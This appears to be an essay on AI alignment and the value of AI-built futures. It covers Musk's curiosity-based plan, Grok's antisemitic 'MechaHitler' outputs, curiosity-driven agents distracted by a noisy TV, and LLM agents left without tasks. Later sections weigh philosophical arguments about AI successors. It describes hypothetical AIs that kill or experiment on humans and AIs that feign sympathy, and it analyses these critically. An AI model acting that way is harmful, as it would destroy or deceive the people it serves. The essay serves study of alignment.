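Yudkowsky and Soares think Grok has already shown how little control xAI has over its AI. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that xAI told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that the evidence supported. Grok then called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. This is good evidence that xAI couldn't predict what its instructions would do. It is weaker evidence about curiosity, because xAI was adjusting how Grok talked about politics rather than training it to want to understand the universe.

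Musk's answer is to build tools that trace a bad thought to its origin in the AI's training, and to test AI against physics, because a rocket with a design error blows up. The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, replied that Nazi and Soviet scientists also discovered new physics. So an AI could be honest about rockets and still be indifferent to people.

A truthful AI also needs a way to choose which truths to look for. A complete list of the serial numbers on Belgian banknotes could be accurate, but hardly anyone would want to read it. What people are curious about depends partly on what they care about. To give an AI a human sense of what is interesting, developers would therefore have to capture a large part of human values, and Musk hoped curiosity would spare them that work.

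### More interesting than rocks

Patel asked whether humans are the most interesting collection of atoms. Musk replied that "we're more interesting than rocks". Patel pointed out that an AI could turn us into something more interesting. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz makes the same objection in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* (2026). A maximizer compares humanity with everything else it could do with the same matter and energy, and humanity could be more interesting than Mars without being the most interesting of those options.

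Musk's better reply was that most of what colonises the galaxy will be robots, and that eliminating humanity would let the AI make only a few more of them. The Earth receives about half a billionth of the Sun's light, and the galaxy has at least 100 billion stars, so an AI that already had the rest of the galaxy would give up almost nothing by leaving us alone. It would also learn less from one more identical robot than from the next thousand years of human history.

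Mowshowitz asks why the robots would have to be identical. If the AI cares about variety, it can make them all different. This doesn't fully answer Musk, because an AI with a billion kinds of robot might still want the one civilisation it didn't design. A bigger problem is that the AI could keep the information without keeping the people. Alexander predicts that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan everyone, vaporise the originals as inconvenient, and run simulations of humans, most of them crude. Later it would lose interest and take the Earth apart to build a very large particle accelerator. Musk's calculation also assumes that the AI already has a galaxy. Early on, it might have only the Earth, and people would be using a large part of what it could reach.

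An AI that aims for understanding rather than interest raises a further problem, because a simple universe is easier to understand than a complicated one. Mowshowitz notes that "where will humanity go?" is easiest to answer if the answer is "nowhere". Such an AI could have a reason to build S, the simple universe, and develop a perfectly good theory of everything in it.

### Fruit flies and nature reserves

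Even if humans are the most interesting things in the galaxy, that may not be good for them. Alexander points out that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and their research usually harms the flies. Scientists have also built colonies of contented rats to see what would happen. Once they found out, they went back to experiments such as timing how long a rat struggles before it drowns. A curious AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in If Anyone Builds It that happy, healthy, free humans aren't an efficient way to produce truths.

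When Patel remarked that humans want to understand the universe but haven't been expanding the chimpanzees' territory, Musk replied that we have at least given them protected zones. By October 2026 Musk was making the comparison himself. 虎嗅网's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), a Chinese translation of parts of an interview with his biographer Walter Isaacson, reports that he expected a superintelligence to treat people like chimpanzees in a reserve, watching from a distance rather than ruling them.

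This is more plausible than the fruit fly example suggests. A biologist who wants to know how chimpanzees live learns more in a forest than in a laboratory, so an AI that was curious about human history might interfere as little as possible. But then it would have no reason to stop a plague or a war, since these would be part of the history it was studying. Humans have also studied chimpanzees in both places, and for decades researchers wanted them for laboratories because they are so much like us. The people who set up reserves were often fond of chimpanzees as well as curious about them. Musk's argument works only if the AI has something like that fondness, which curiosity alone doesn't supply.

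The same worry applies to a universe with no humans in it. A curious AI might create trillions of minds to see how they behave. Alexander doesn't know whether simulated people would be conscious, and thinks the AI wouldn't care. If they were conscious and misery turned out to be informative, this version of C would be worse than a universe of paperclips.

### Whose morality?

Musk's plan looks stronger next to the alternatives. He said in 2023 that anyone who tries to program morality into an AI has to ask "whose morality". Alexander shares the worry, because an AI that permanently enforced the values of San Francisco professionals in 2023 could end moral progress, even if those values are mostly good. People once accepted slavery, and some of them gave it up after noticing that it contradicted their other principles. An AI that cared about truth might also notice contradictions in our values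 that an AI ordered to defend a fixed list of opinions might miss.

Musk adds that forcing an AI to accept contradictory claims could drive it insane. His example is HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which has orders to take the astronauts to a monolith but hide from them what it is, so it decides to deliver them dead. The example is fictional and isn't evidence, but it describes a real hazard of giving a capable machine conflicting orders.

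Choosing curiosity doesn't avoid the question of whose values to use, however. Alexander says Musk would still be deciding the AI's goal, but indirectly and irreversibly. If he built an AI that followed orders, he could order it to be curious and then tell it to stop if it began to dissect people. An AI that notices contradictions among moral principles also needs decent principles to start with. Alexander would eventually like to draw these from human literature, but only after developers can reliably get an AI to follow any instruction at all.

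Musk's remaining defence is that nobody can control a superintelligence, so giving it a promising motive is the best anyone can do. This defence applies only if someone builds one, and Mowshowitz quotes a reply from Rob Bensinger, who prefers an international ban.

### Curiosity without a score

Researchers have built simple curious agents, and their behaviour gives some idea of what novelty-seeking produces by itself. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, ran such agents in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, *Super Mario Bros.* and some mazes. In the main experiments the agents received no points for winning and no signal when a game ended. Their only reward was surprise:

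reward = −log *p*(what happened next | what the agent saw and did)

The agent gets a reward of 1 bit for an event it thought had a 1-in-2 chance, and about 10 bits for one it thought had a 1-in-1,000 chance. In practice the researchers used the squared error of the agent's prediction, which works in much the same way. Unlike compression progress, this method rewards the agent for being wrong, whether or not it then learns anything.

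The agents played surprisingly well. With the better of two methods for simplifying the picture on the screen, they scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games. A Mario agent discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. In *Breakout*, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, the pattern of remaining bricks becomes less predictable with every hit, so an agent that seeks surprises keeps hitting bricks. It also avoids dying, because that would return it to a familiar screen. Two curious agents playing *Pong* kept their rallies going so long that they broke the software running the game.

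Burda and colleagues give much of the credit to the people who designed the games. A good designer puts something new behind each obstacle, so an agent looking for novelty does what the designer wanted. In games where finding novelty didn't lead to points, such as *Ice Hockey*, a curious agent could score lower than one pressing buttons at random.

They also tested what happens when an environment offers an endless supply of worthless novelty. An agent had to cross a maze of nine rooms to reach a goal. It never got there without curiosity, but usually learned to reach the goal every time once curiosity was added. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent a button that switched to a random channel. If the television had 32 equally likely channels, the agent would be rewarded for 5 bits of surprise on every press, indefinitely, and would get nothing for a corridor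 it had learned to predict. The television drastically slowed the agents' learning, although some eventually reached the goal consistently.

An AI that maximized this kind of curiosity would have a reason to build the universe of random noise. Rewarding learning instead of surprise, as Schmidhuber does, solves the television problem, but an agent could still be distracted by Yudkowsky's boxes and by less exotic things.

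### Asking a language model what is interesting

*OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that endlessly rearranges silverware. Each arrangement is slightly new and the agent can learn it, so a formula that rewards learning would keep rewarding the agent. Zhang and colleagues argue that every simple formula for interestingness fails in a similar way. They instead use a language model to judge what is interesting, because it was trained on an enormous amount of writing about what interests or bores people.

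They tested the idea in *Crafter*, a two-dimensional game like *Minecraft*. They chose 15 tasks they considered interesting, such as making a stone pickaxe. They added 90 boring ones, such as collecting two, three or four pieces of wood, and 1,023 that were impossible for the agent. One agent practised tasks at random. Another mostly practised the tasks on which its success rate was changing fastest. A third did the same, but the language model GPT-3 picked out the boring tasks, and the agent cut their chance of selection to a thousandth. The table gives the median results of ten runs. A task counts as learned if the agent succeeds at it at least 20% of the time.

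| How the agent chose tasks | Interesting tasks learned (of 15) | Interesting and boring tasks learned (of 105) | Average success on interesting tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 3 | 4 | 10% |
| By learning progress | 9 | 55 | 52% |
| By learning progress and GPT-3's judgment | 14 | 82 | 78% |

GPT-3 also labelled "gather wood" as no more interesting than "collect wood" for an agent that can already do it. In a simulated kitchen, GPT-4 invented the tasks itself, and the agent again learned more than it did with random tasks. *OMNI-EPIC* (2024) extended the method to tasks with newly written environments. A language model compares each new task with the most similar ones in an archive and judges whether it is different enough to add.

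This is probably the best experimental support for Musk's hope that an AI might share our sense of what is interesting. The support is limited because GPT-3 was predicting what humans would like, which an AI can do without finding the same things interesting or boring itself. The researchers also gave it instructions and examples, and had decided beforehand which tasks counted as interesting.

### AI systems with nothing to do

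In more recent experiments, *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025) gave six language models a memory and a way to message a human operator, and told them in the prompt that they had no task and could do what they wanted. Szeider ran each model three times, for ten cycles each, and used the notes from each cycle to start the next.

The models set themselves a project in seven of the 18 runs, ran experiments on their own thinking in four, and philosophised about their own nature in seven. One copy of OpenAI's o3 read up on ant colonies, thought of a chemical trail that repels ants instead of attracting them, turned the idea into an algorithm, and then found four bugs in its code without being able to run it. A copy of Google's Gemini predicted its own next action, got it wrong, and called the result an "exciting discovery".

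Runs of the same model varied much less than runs of different models. All three runs of o3 and all three of GPT-5 produced projects, while all three of Anthropic's Claude Opus turned to philosophy. Only Grok 4 showed all three patterns. The models had some outside guidance. The prompt described them as designed for "continuous exploration", and the operator answered their questions, telling the Gemini agent, for example, that it had to generate its own goals. Szeider thinks the patterns probably reflect the models' training data and design. Ten cycles are too few to show whether a model would ever run out of ideas.

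A much longer experiment suggests that it might. Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, had three copies of a language model talk to one another for 1,000 rounds with no topic, roles or reward. They did this three times with each of five models. To track the meaning of the conversation, they used a program that turns text into a list of numbers, *e*, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They then measured how far each block of ten rounds, *t*, had moved from the first block:

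distance = 1 − cos(*e*ₜ, *e*₁)

A distance of 0 means the two lists point in the same direction, and unrelated texts score much higher. The models kept using new words to the end, but over the last 500 rounds their average distance from the start was only 0.19.

The researchers tried 13 ways to make the conversations more varied, including mixing different models, adding speakers, telling the models to be diverse and disturbing them at random every 30 rounds. None worked reliably. When they made the model Phi-4 choose its words as randomly as possible, its vocabulary grew about 36-fold, but its distance from the start fell from 0.15 to 0.02. They also trained a model to produce diverse output. Its separate runs became more different from one another, but only because each run repeated its own nonsense. This is a small, real example of the problem with complexity formulas that the earlier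 section on noise described in theory.

"Collapse" may be too strong for the main result. Another measure of variety runs from nearly 0, when every remark means the same thing, to 1, when all are unrelated. On this scale, the variety within the conversations fell by only 0.02 over time, while Reddit discussions of similar topics and length scored about 0.31 higher than the models' conversations. The two figures come from somewhat different samples, but they suggest that the models' talk was narrow from the beginning and became slightly narrower. The people on Reddit could also draw on their jobs, their families and the day's news, while the models had only their own transcript.

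Other studies found similar repetition. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025), many conversations between two models eventually became repetitive, though a limit of 50 tokens, or word fragments, often cut the models off mid-sentence. *Cultural Alien Sampler* (2025) measured how often AI artists reused concepts from their other runs. A GPT model choosing from a fixed list did so 59% of the time, and one that could use any concept did so 74% of the time, though this was measured slightly differently. Humans reused concepts significantly less often, and so did a method the researchers designed to balance originality with coherence. So repetition isn't inevitable, but in this case people had to decide what counted as original and coherent.

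### From video games to a galaxy

Some of these results depend on the agents' weaknesses. A superintelligence might never get stuck in a conversation, and its telescopes and laboratories would give it new things to talk about. Kong and colleagues saw no sign that the more capable of the ten models they tested did better, but they don't claim this will hold for future models. They also didn't test whether the models could make discoveries, so an AI with a problem to work on might be far more inventive than one with nothing to do.

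The television problem is different because it comes from what the reward counts. A more intelligent agent seeking only surprise would build a bigger television. Small experiments are therefore quite good at exposing a flawed goal but much worse at showing that a goal is safe, since a weak agent may fail to find the strange option that scores highest.

The experiments measured points, completed tasks or distances between texts, not whether the results were worth having for their own sake. Where the results look worthwhile, it is usually because people designed the game, labelled the tasks or wrote the prompt. An AI alone in a galaxy would have no game designer to give it worthwhile things to find. It might have a sense of what is interesting, absorbed from human writing, but nobody would be there to tell it to use that sense, as the researchers did in *OMNI*.

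## A beautiful world that nobody sees

Suppose the intricate universe, C, contains no minds. If C is still better than the tiled universe, S, then structure must have value even when nobody perceives it. Moral philosophers were debating the value of unseen worlds long before AI became a concern.

In the chapter "Hedonism" of *Principia Ethica* (1903), the English philosopher G. E. Moore asks readers to compare two worlds. The first contains whatever they most admire on Earth, such as mountains, sunsets and the sea, all in perfect proportion. The second is "simply one heap of filth". No human has ever seen either world, or ever could. Moore thinks it is better for the beautiful world to exist than the ugly one, and that we would have a duty to produce it if we could do nothing more valuable.

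He was answering Henry Sidgwick, a leading utilitarian of the previous generation. Sidgwick had written that no one would consider it rational to aim at beauty in nature "apart from any possible contemplation of it by human beings". In Sidgwick's view, people who call beauty objective usually mean only that one standard of beauty is valid for all minds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore’s Moral Philosophy* (2005), the two men held similar forms of moral realism. So they agreed that some things are good no matter who judges them, but disagreed about which things.

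Moore also quotes Sidgwick's two arguments that beauty and knowledge matter only through the happiness of sentient beings. The first, in *Hedonism*, is that when we "sit down in a cool hour", we can't justify caring about them in any other way. The second is that ordinary people praise beauty and knowledge roughly in proportion to the pleasure they produce. For example, people admire science most when it has proved useful and tend to complain of wasted effort when it seems useless. Sidgwick admitted that this isn't conclusive, because some cultivated people do value art and knowledge apart from pleasure. The pattern could also arise because beauty is good in itself and people enjoy noticing what is good.

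Even if Moore is right about his two worlds, that doesn't settle whether C is better than S, because his worlds differ in beauty, and a heap of filth may be at least as complicated as a sunset. He also tells readers to fill the beautiful world with things they admire, while C's structures serve only alien drives. C could be intricate and hideous, and someone who shares Moore's view might prefer neat rows of paperclips.

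### Judging a thing by itself

Moore called his test for intrinsic value the method of isolation. To find out whether something has such value, we imagine it existing completely alone and ask whether its existence would be good. To compare two things, we imagine each alone and ask which would be better. As Lamb points out in *The Last Man* (2018), this excludes any instrumental value the things have.

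The method suits universes better than paintings, because a universe already has nothing outside it. A painting imagined as existing alone loses its painter, its rivals and its place in the history of art, and some of its value may depend on these.

In *The Ideal*, a later chapter of *Principia Ethica*, Moore calls the value of unseen beauty "so small as to be negligible" compared with the value of being conscious of beauty. He thinks the pleasures of human company and the enjoyment of beautiful objects are by far the most valuable things we know of.

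He still thinks it matters whether the objects are real. He imagines someone who spends eternity contemplating beautiful scenery and talking to admirable people, none of them real. He thinks a universe containing only this person would be much worse than one in which the scenery and the people existed. The scenery by itself is worth too little to explain much of the difference. It matters more that the person's belief in the scenery would be true. On this view, C's structures could add a good deal to the life of a mind that knew about them, but almost nothing to a universe without such a mind.

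By 1912 Moore no longer gave a beautiful world that nobody sees even a small value. In "Intrinsic Value", the last chapter of *Ethics*, he writes that nothing seems to be good in itself unless it contains both some feeling and some other form of consciousness. He presents this as his impression and does not claim to prove it. Lamb quotes a firmer statement by Moore from 1942, that no state of affairs can be good unless somebody is having an experience.

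Moore could say this and still give beauty great importance, because he denied that the value of a whole must equal the sum of the values of its parts. Suppose a simple pleasure is worth 1 by itself and a beautiful object is worth 0. Moore could still value the enjoyment of that object at 10, even though the parts add up to only 1.

Everything good in itself also seems to him to be a complex whole with a considerable variety of parts, so pleasure alone would not be good, however intense. But he insists that many wholes with both complexity and consciousness are bad or indifferent. On this later view, C is worth nothing if it has no minds, and Dai's imagined universe of orgasmium is worth nothing if it contains only pleasure.

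### Diversity brought into unity

Robert Nozick's theory of value implies that C could be valuable without any minds. In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), he argued that most value is a matter of "organic unity". Moore had used that phrase for a whole whose value differs from the sum of its parts' values, but Nozick meant diverse material unified into a whole. If two things are equally unified, the more diverse one has more organic unity, and if they are equally diverse, the more unified one does.

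Nozick's evidence is that people already seem to rank things this way. They admire paintings that unite many colours, textures and themes, and prefer scientific theories that explain many different facts, as Newton's did, to theories that explain one or two. They value people above worms. *The Moral Problem and Nozick's Theory of Value* (2021), a sympathetic essay on the theory, finds this evidence "underwhelming", because Nozick cites sources that support him without surveying the fields or answering contrary views. Its author accepts the point about science but prefers films with simple plots, and strongly objects to using organic unity to rank human lives. The author also finds it obvious that pleasure is good in itself, but not at all obvious that organic unity is.

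Kelly (2014), in *Value Monism, Richness, And Environmental Ethics*, turns the idea into a formula:

richness = unity × variety

Identical paperclips have too little variety to score well, and random noise has too little unity. Leibniz ranked possible universes in a similar way. An alien machine with thousands of kinds of parts, all working together, should be far richer than either.

Kelly objects that if unity is just the lack of variety, doubling the variety halves the unity, so their product never changes. The paperclips might score 100 × 0.01, the noise 0.01 × 100 and the machine 1 × 1, so all three products would equal 1.

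He therefore measures variety in the object and unity in the best explanation of that variety. The explanation has to resemble a law. In the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, the numbers vary, but each one after the first two is the sum of the two before it. The language of James Joyce's novel *A Portrait of the Artist as a Young Man* also varies a lot, and the reader accepts this because it matures as the hero grows up.

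Under this version, a galaxy filled with the digits of pi might be very rich, because one short rule generates an endless sequence with no repeating pattern. Kelly could reply that ten digits in different orders don't amount to much variety, but he would then have to say which differences count, much as someone measuring apparent complexity has to choose how much to blur.

Nozick's theory also favours versions of C whose structures all serve one drive over versions whose structures serve a hundred unrelated drives, because the former have more unity. The mines, laboratories and factories of a paperclip maximizer would also have a great deal of organic unity, so S could be valuable while the AI was still building it. The same goes for an efficient secret police force, with its informers, files and cells. Nozick doesn't claim that organic unity is the only good, so he can say that the suffering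 the force causes outweighs it. But few people would think that the force's unity counts in its favour at all.

Even on this theory, C would be better with an audience. Nozick argues that celebrating or caring for a valuable thing unites a person with it, which creates further organic unity.

### The last man

Environmental philosophers have a practical reason to ask about value without an audience: they want to know whether a forest matters apart from what people get out of it. In "Value as Richness" (1982), Peter Miller looked for a kind of value in nature that doesn't depend on anyone's psychology. Kelly's theory has a similar purpose. He considers living things the best examples of richness. A human body, for instance, has more than 200 types of cell, and one set of genetic instructions helps to explain them all. Losing a species makes the living world less varied, and a soda can in a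 Brazilian rainforest makes the forest less unified. The dissertation *Intrinsic Value, Organic Unity and Environmental Philosophy* uses organic unity in the same way to explain the value of non-human nature.

The best-known thought experiment in this field comes from Richard Routley, a philosopher at the Australian National University. In a 1973 paper, he imagined that the last man alive sets about destroying every animal and plant, perhaps painlessly. He harms no other person, so he complies with the principle that people may do what they wish as long as they don't harm others or irreparably harm themselves. Routley thought the man was acting wrongly and concluded that the principle was false. Lamb notes that Routley drew no conclusion about intrinsic value in that paper, although later writers did.

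Some readers may condemn the man only because he seems to be killing for fun. Routley offered them a second example, in which radiation has left a large population unable to have children. They humanely kill all the wild animals, empty the seas of fish and replace the forests with quarries and plantations. They may be meeting reasonable needs, or keeping busy so that they worry less about extinction. Routley thought they behaved badly too. A simpler way to remove the bad motive is to imagine that the last man dies peacefully and an asteroid sterilises the Earth the next day. If that still seems a loss, his character can't be the whole explanation.

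But the Earth that the last man leaves behind still has animals with minds. A hedonist can object to killing them, even painlessly, because they would otherwise have gone on enjoying their lives. To test whether structure matters by itself, the thought experiment should have the last man destroy a planet with only plants on it, or one with no life at all.

In 1974 Routley's colleague Stanley Benn considered works of art instead. He imagined that all human beings, and any other persons, were going to die next Christmas Day. He thought anyone who cared about art would feel additional regret if some outstanding works perished too. Lamb doubts that many people share this intuition. Don Mannison, another Australian philosopher, held that there are no values in a world without valuers. He objected that such cases only show how some people feel about a situation, when their defenders need to show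 that one response is right.

### Museums inside a planet

A participant in *Is a paperclipper better than nothing?* proposed a case much closer to a mindless C. Two lifeless planets both look like plain rock. One is rock all the way through, while the other contains replicas of every museum and library on Earth, which nobody will ever find. One person replied that they would choose the planet with the museums if everything else were equal, but not if it cost five dollars. Another saw no extra value in it.

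A third participant replied with a different test, in which you pick anything you want and consider how much you would value it if it existed forever beyond your reach. Many parents would still care very much whether a child on a departing spaceship had a happy life, even if they could never hear from the child again. But the child would be there to live that life. The test removes only the person making the choice, whereas the hidden museums have nobody at all to see them.

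The table compares these cases with the earlier ones.

| Case | Life | History | Someone to blame | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore's beautiful world | Trees | Not stated | No | Good in itself, though Moore later disagreed |
| The last man's Earth | Plants and animals | Billions of years | Yes | Routley thought destroying it was wrong |
| Benn's works of art | None | Original works | Not necessarily | Benn felt extra regret, but Lamb thinks few people would |
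| The hidden museums | None | Copies | No | Worth less than five dollars, or nothing |

All four cases involve complex things, so complexity alone doesn't explain why the responses differ. Objections are strongest where there is life, including animals that can feel, and weakest where there are only lifeless copies. Richness doesn't predict this pattern well. Kelly says the *Mona Lisa* would be just as rich if it had appeared at random, so a perfect replica should be as rich as the original.

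History may account for part of the difference. Vidal and Delahaye observed that a second copy of a book adds little while the first survives. If the hidden museums held the only remaining traces of human culture, the person who wouldn't pay five dollars might have paid more. These are the opinions of a few philosophers and forum users, but they give some reason to think that life and history matter more than complexity. Because the cases differ in several ways at once, we can't tell how much each contributes.

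### The spectator in the imagination

Sprigge (2000), in *Is the esse of intrinsic value percipi?*, suggests that when Moore thought he was conceiving of a beautiful world with nobody in it, he was really conceiving of that world as it appears to someone who enjoys it. It is hard to picture a sunset, for example, without picturing how it looks from somewhere.

Sprigge supports this with an argument about motivation. If something has intrinsic value, he says, believing that it could exist must have some tendency to make us want it to exist. He thinks pleasure has this attraction by its nature and that nothing outside experience does. When he tries to imagine value in a world without consciousness, he finds that he is giving the scene an emotional appeal that only an experience could have.

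Part of the objection is easy to answer. People can picture something that nobody sees, such as the Earth before any creature had eyes. Picturing it from a point of view doesn't imply that anyone was there to see it. A participant in the discussion of the paperclip maximizer made the related point that people can prefer one future to another now, even if nobody will experience either.

This shows that the preference makes sense, but Sprigge also gives a reason to distrust it. If Moore's readers choose the beautiful world because they enjoy picturing it, their choice is poor evidence that the world would be good unseen. The hidden museums are a fairer test because readers picture only two grey rocks and know that one has something inside. One person still had a preference, but it wasn't worth five dollars to them. We should expect roughly this result if most of the appeal of Moore's world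 comes from imagining someone seeing it, although it could also be because the museums contain copies.

### How far a negligible value can add up

The participant who suggested the tie-breaker described at the start was thinking of unseen beauty. This participant thought that even a tiny amount of flourishing life would be better than a lifeless universe full of beautiful things, but that a beautiful lifeless universe might still be better than an ugly one. Moore comes close to this view in *Principia Ethica*. He says that, as things are, we must always put the pursuit of a greater good before the pursuit of mere beauty, provided the greater good is "equally attainable". That leaves open whether an enormous amount of unseen beauty could outweigh a small amount of something better.

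If such values add up without limit, unseen beauty could outweigh human lives. Suppose an unseen beautiful planet is worth a billionth as much as a planet of flourishing people, and C has 10²⁰ such beautiful planets. C is then worth as much as 100 billion planets of flourishing people, so an AI could justify killing everyone on Earth to make room for sculptures nobody will ever see. Anyone who finds this absurd can follow the later Moore and give unseen beauty no value. Those who still prefer the beautiful world can cap the total value of its beauty, or use it only as a tie-breaker. The responses to the hidden museums don't support giving it more weight than that.

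Unseen beauty could make C better than S as a tie-breaker, provided that neither contains minds and C is more beautiful. But it would almost never affect an actual choice, because real options are hardly ever exactly tied. If one universe had even a one-in-a-trillion greater chance of containing somebody who flourished, that would decide the matter regardless of beauty. One participant who preferred a paperclip maximizer to a dead universe thought the difference so small that a slight chance of some other outcome could easily reverse the choice. Someone choosing between C and S would therefore do better to find out whether anything in C's machinery can feel than to judge how beautiful C is.

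## An intricate AI civilisation without experience, or with alien experience

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagines a society full of structures more intricate and intelligent than anything on Earth today, but without any being that is conscious or whose welfare matters. Its economic miracles benefit nobody, and he compares it to a Disneyland with no children. Moore used unseen sunsets to ask whether beauty has value without an audience, and Bostrom's example lets us ask the same about intelligence, since his society also plans, trades and invents.

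In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) had already described how such a society might arise. People copy their minds into computers, and the copies compete for work. A copy that needs arithmetic for its accounts can rent it from a specialist program, and later do the same for language and decision-making. Copies that insist on doing everything themselves are less efficient, and competitors eventually replace them, leaving a thriving economy of modules. According to *Superintelligence 18*, a reading group's summary of part of Bostrom's later book, minds may lose consciousness in the long run if being conscious isn't the most effective way for them to earn wages.

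Bostrom sees no fundamental moral difference between a mind made of neurons and one made of silicon, and he doesn't object to the loss of humans as such. He thinks the catastrophe would be that these are the wrong kind of machines. He compares them to companies and states, which are extremely complex but which most people value only for what they do for somebody. When a company no longer does anyone any good, people close it without feeling that they have killed someone. This suggests that people don't value organisation for its own sake, at least when they are sure it feels nothing.

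The example removes consciousness and morally important welfare together, so it can't show that such welfare depends on consciousness. Someone who thinks an unconscious agent can fare well or badly will deny that the society is empty. The example also assumes that such intelligence can exist without consciousness.

### Could anything so capable feel nothing?

Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes about the effects of AI, suspects that it may be hard to build an AI civilisation without consciousness. In a 2024 essay he points out that many people consider both octopuses and humans conscious, although their last common ancestor was a primitive worm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness evolved separately in both lines, it probably isn't a rare accident. Most scientific theories also explain consciousness by how a mind handles information, not by what the mind is made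 of. Global workspace theory, for example, holds roughly that a mind is conscious of whatever information it makes available to many of its parts at once, which an AI could also do.

A commenter named Rohin replied that evolution had to put learning and thinking in the same brain, in octopuses as in humans, and that pleasure and pain may be how such a brain learns while it is running. AI developers can separate learning from thinking, so AI may lack these feelings. During training, an algorithm adjusts the AI according to its score, but the AI doesn't receive the score as something it could feel. Rohin put the chance that something like this is right at about 20%, and called the number "very made-up".

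This is a reason to doubt that today's training methods produce pleasure and pain, but it doesn't rule out other kinds of experience. It also applies less to the builders of the intricate universe, C, if they keep learning as they work. Taylor and Yudkowsky's disagreement about a single paperclip maximizer stemmed from much the same uncertainty, which nobody has a test to resolve.

### Paperclips and wristwatches

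The builders might be conscious. Barnett imagines a civilisation of paperclip makers who get real satisfaction from every new paperclip, and compares them to a person who longs for a luxury wristwatch. The desire for the watch, considered alone, doesn't seem much worthier to him than the desire for the paperclip. In both cases somebody gets what they wanted and feels good about it. He concludes that an AI's goals can be arbitrary without making its future worthless.

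He argues this from total utilitarianism, which adds up the welfare of everyone who exists, human or not. On this view, he finds it plausible that giving AI human preferences is roughly neutral, because the AIs will satisfy whatever preferences they have. But people alive today want to go on living, and he thinks that is a strong reason to make AI share human preferences, so he doesn't conclude that human extinction would be fine.

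The wristwatch example shows that a silly goal can be part of a good life. It is less helpful for judging a whole universe, because the watch lover probably also has friends and other pleasures, and doesn't use a galaxy's resources to make watches. Barnett's point supports the tiled universe, S, less than it supports C. A paperclip maximizer would get rid of its happy workers and its researchers once they stopped being useful, whereas satisfying C's drives might continue to require builders.

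Barnett also doubts that real AI would want anything as strange as paperclips. Developers train AI largely on human writing, so he expects it to pick up human ideas of what is valuable and to have preferences that resemble ours without matching them. He admits that an AI could learn the ideas without the preferences, much as an anthropologist can learn a religion's rules without joining it. If he is right, C is less likely to exist, since its drives match nothing that humans care about, but this has little bearing on C's value.

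### An automated PepsiCo

In a 2018 essay, Christiano questioned the common feeling that we should be happy for our AI descendants whatever they choose to do. He thinks people feel this way because they compare AI to our children, when comparing it to our companies would be just as accurate. He finds "automated PepsiCo spreading throughout the universe", maximizing profit or some inscrutable remnant of profit, as realistic as the optimists' picture of AI spreading through space and making its own odd kind of art. He says the PepsiCo future might be valuable in itself, but that this is far from obvious.

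Barnett answers that an AI devoted to PepsiCo's profits could still be conscious and enjoy its work. This answer conflates whether an AI's preferences are good ones to satisfy with whether the AI can suffer in a way that should concern us. Christiano's essay already separates these questions, and *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor*, a later response to it, restates them. A conscious AI devoted to PepsiCo's profits might deserve kind treatment and still be a terrible choice to run the galaxy, whereas an unconscious AI that wanted others to flourish could fill the universe with happy, conscious beings.

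Christiano also warns that developers will be able to make AI that is extremely good at *seeming* sympathetic. A PepsiCo of this kind could plead for its rights more movingly than any human, and anyone who doubted it would look like a moral monster. Nobody could tell from the builders' behaviour whether C was Bostrom's empty society or a happy one.

Christiano thinks some AIs without human preferences could deserve control of the future. He calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control than accept a gamble with a 90% chance of an AI that does what humans want and a 10% chance of extinction. If the first outcome is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0, the gamble is worth 90, so a good successor must be worth more than 90. C could be far better than S and still be worth much less than 90.

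Christiano's best candidate is a civilisation that evolves inside a simulation of Earth. The simulators wait until its people are slightly less advanced than we are, then show them the real world and give them control of it. They do this only if a test shows that these people would do the same for another civilisation rather than risk extinction. If every civilisation that passes the test follows this plan, they swap places instead of dying out. Christiano calls the scheme implausible and "completely insane", but he finds the golden rule behind it very compelling, that we should treat a civilisation like ours as we would want it to treat us.

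He would use such a successor only as a fallback if giving AI human preferences looked too difficult, because an AI that follows our wishes leaves us time to think. His rough guess was that a good successor could recover a quarter of the value that humanity would otherwise lose by building the wrong AI, though he said more thought might move the figure to zero or above 90%. None of his conditions concerns intricacy. The simulated people qualify because they have a history like ours and would do the same for us, while a company like PepsiCo could fail the test however elaborate its supply chain was.

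### How much happiness comes as a by-product

Another commenter, Ryan, who works on AI safety, disagreed with Barnett about where future value will come from. Ryan expects almost all of it to come from people who deliberately create it, because a computer designed to produce wonderful experiences will produce far more of them than one that does economic work.

Suppose ordinary work produces 1 unit of value per computer as a by-product. In one universe, AIs use every computer for work. In another, humans use 99% of the computers for work and 1% to create good experiences on purpose. If creating good experiences produces ten times as much value per computer as work does, the human universe is only 9% more valuable. If it produces 10,000 times as much, the human universe is about 101 times as valuable, and whether anyone enjoys their work makes little difference to the total.

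Barnett replied that happiness counts the same whatever the motive, so an AI that selfishly used a computer to make itself ecstatic would add as much value as a philanthropist who did the same for somebody else. Ryan answered that current training methods will probably give AIs preferences about what happens in the world, not about their own experiences. If so, they wouldn't use their computers to make themselves happy, and Barnett's argument would depend on whatever happiness arose as a by-product of their other activities.

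Rohin made a more general argument with a simple model. There are a million possible value systems, and humanity holds a thousand of them, including yours, with equal influence. An AI with human values then gives yours a weight of 1 in 1,000. An AI that picks its own thousand at random has a 1-in-1,000 chance of including yours, so the expected weight is 1 in a million, which makes this AI a thousand times worse by your standards.

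Barnett objected that similar reasoning should make people dread their grandchildren, whose values will also drift. Utilitarianism barely existed 500 years ago. Rohin replied that he shares much more background with future humans than with an AI. He also thinks some humans became utilitarians partly because they feel pleasure, pain and empathy, and an AI may not feel any of these.

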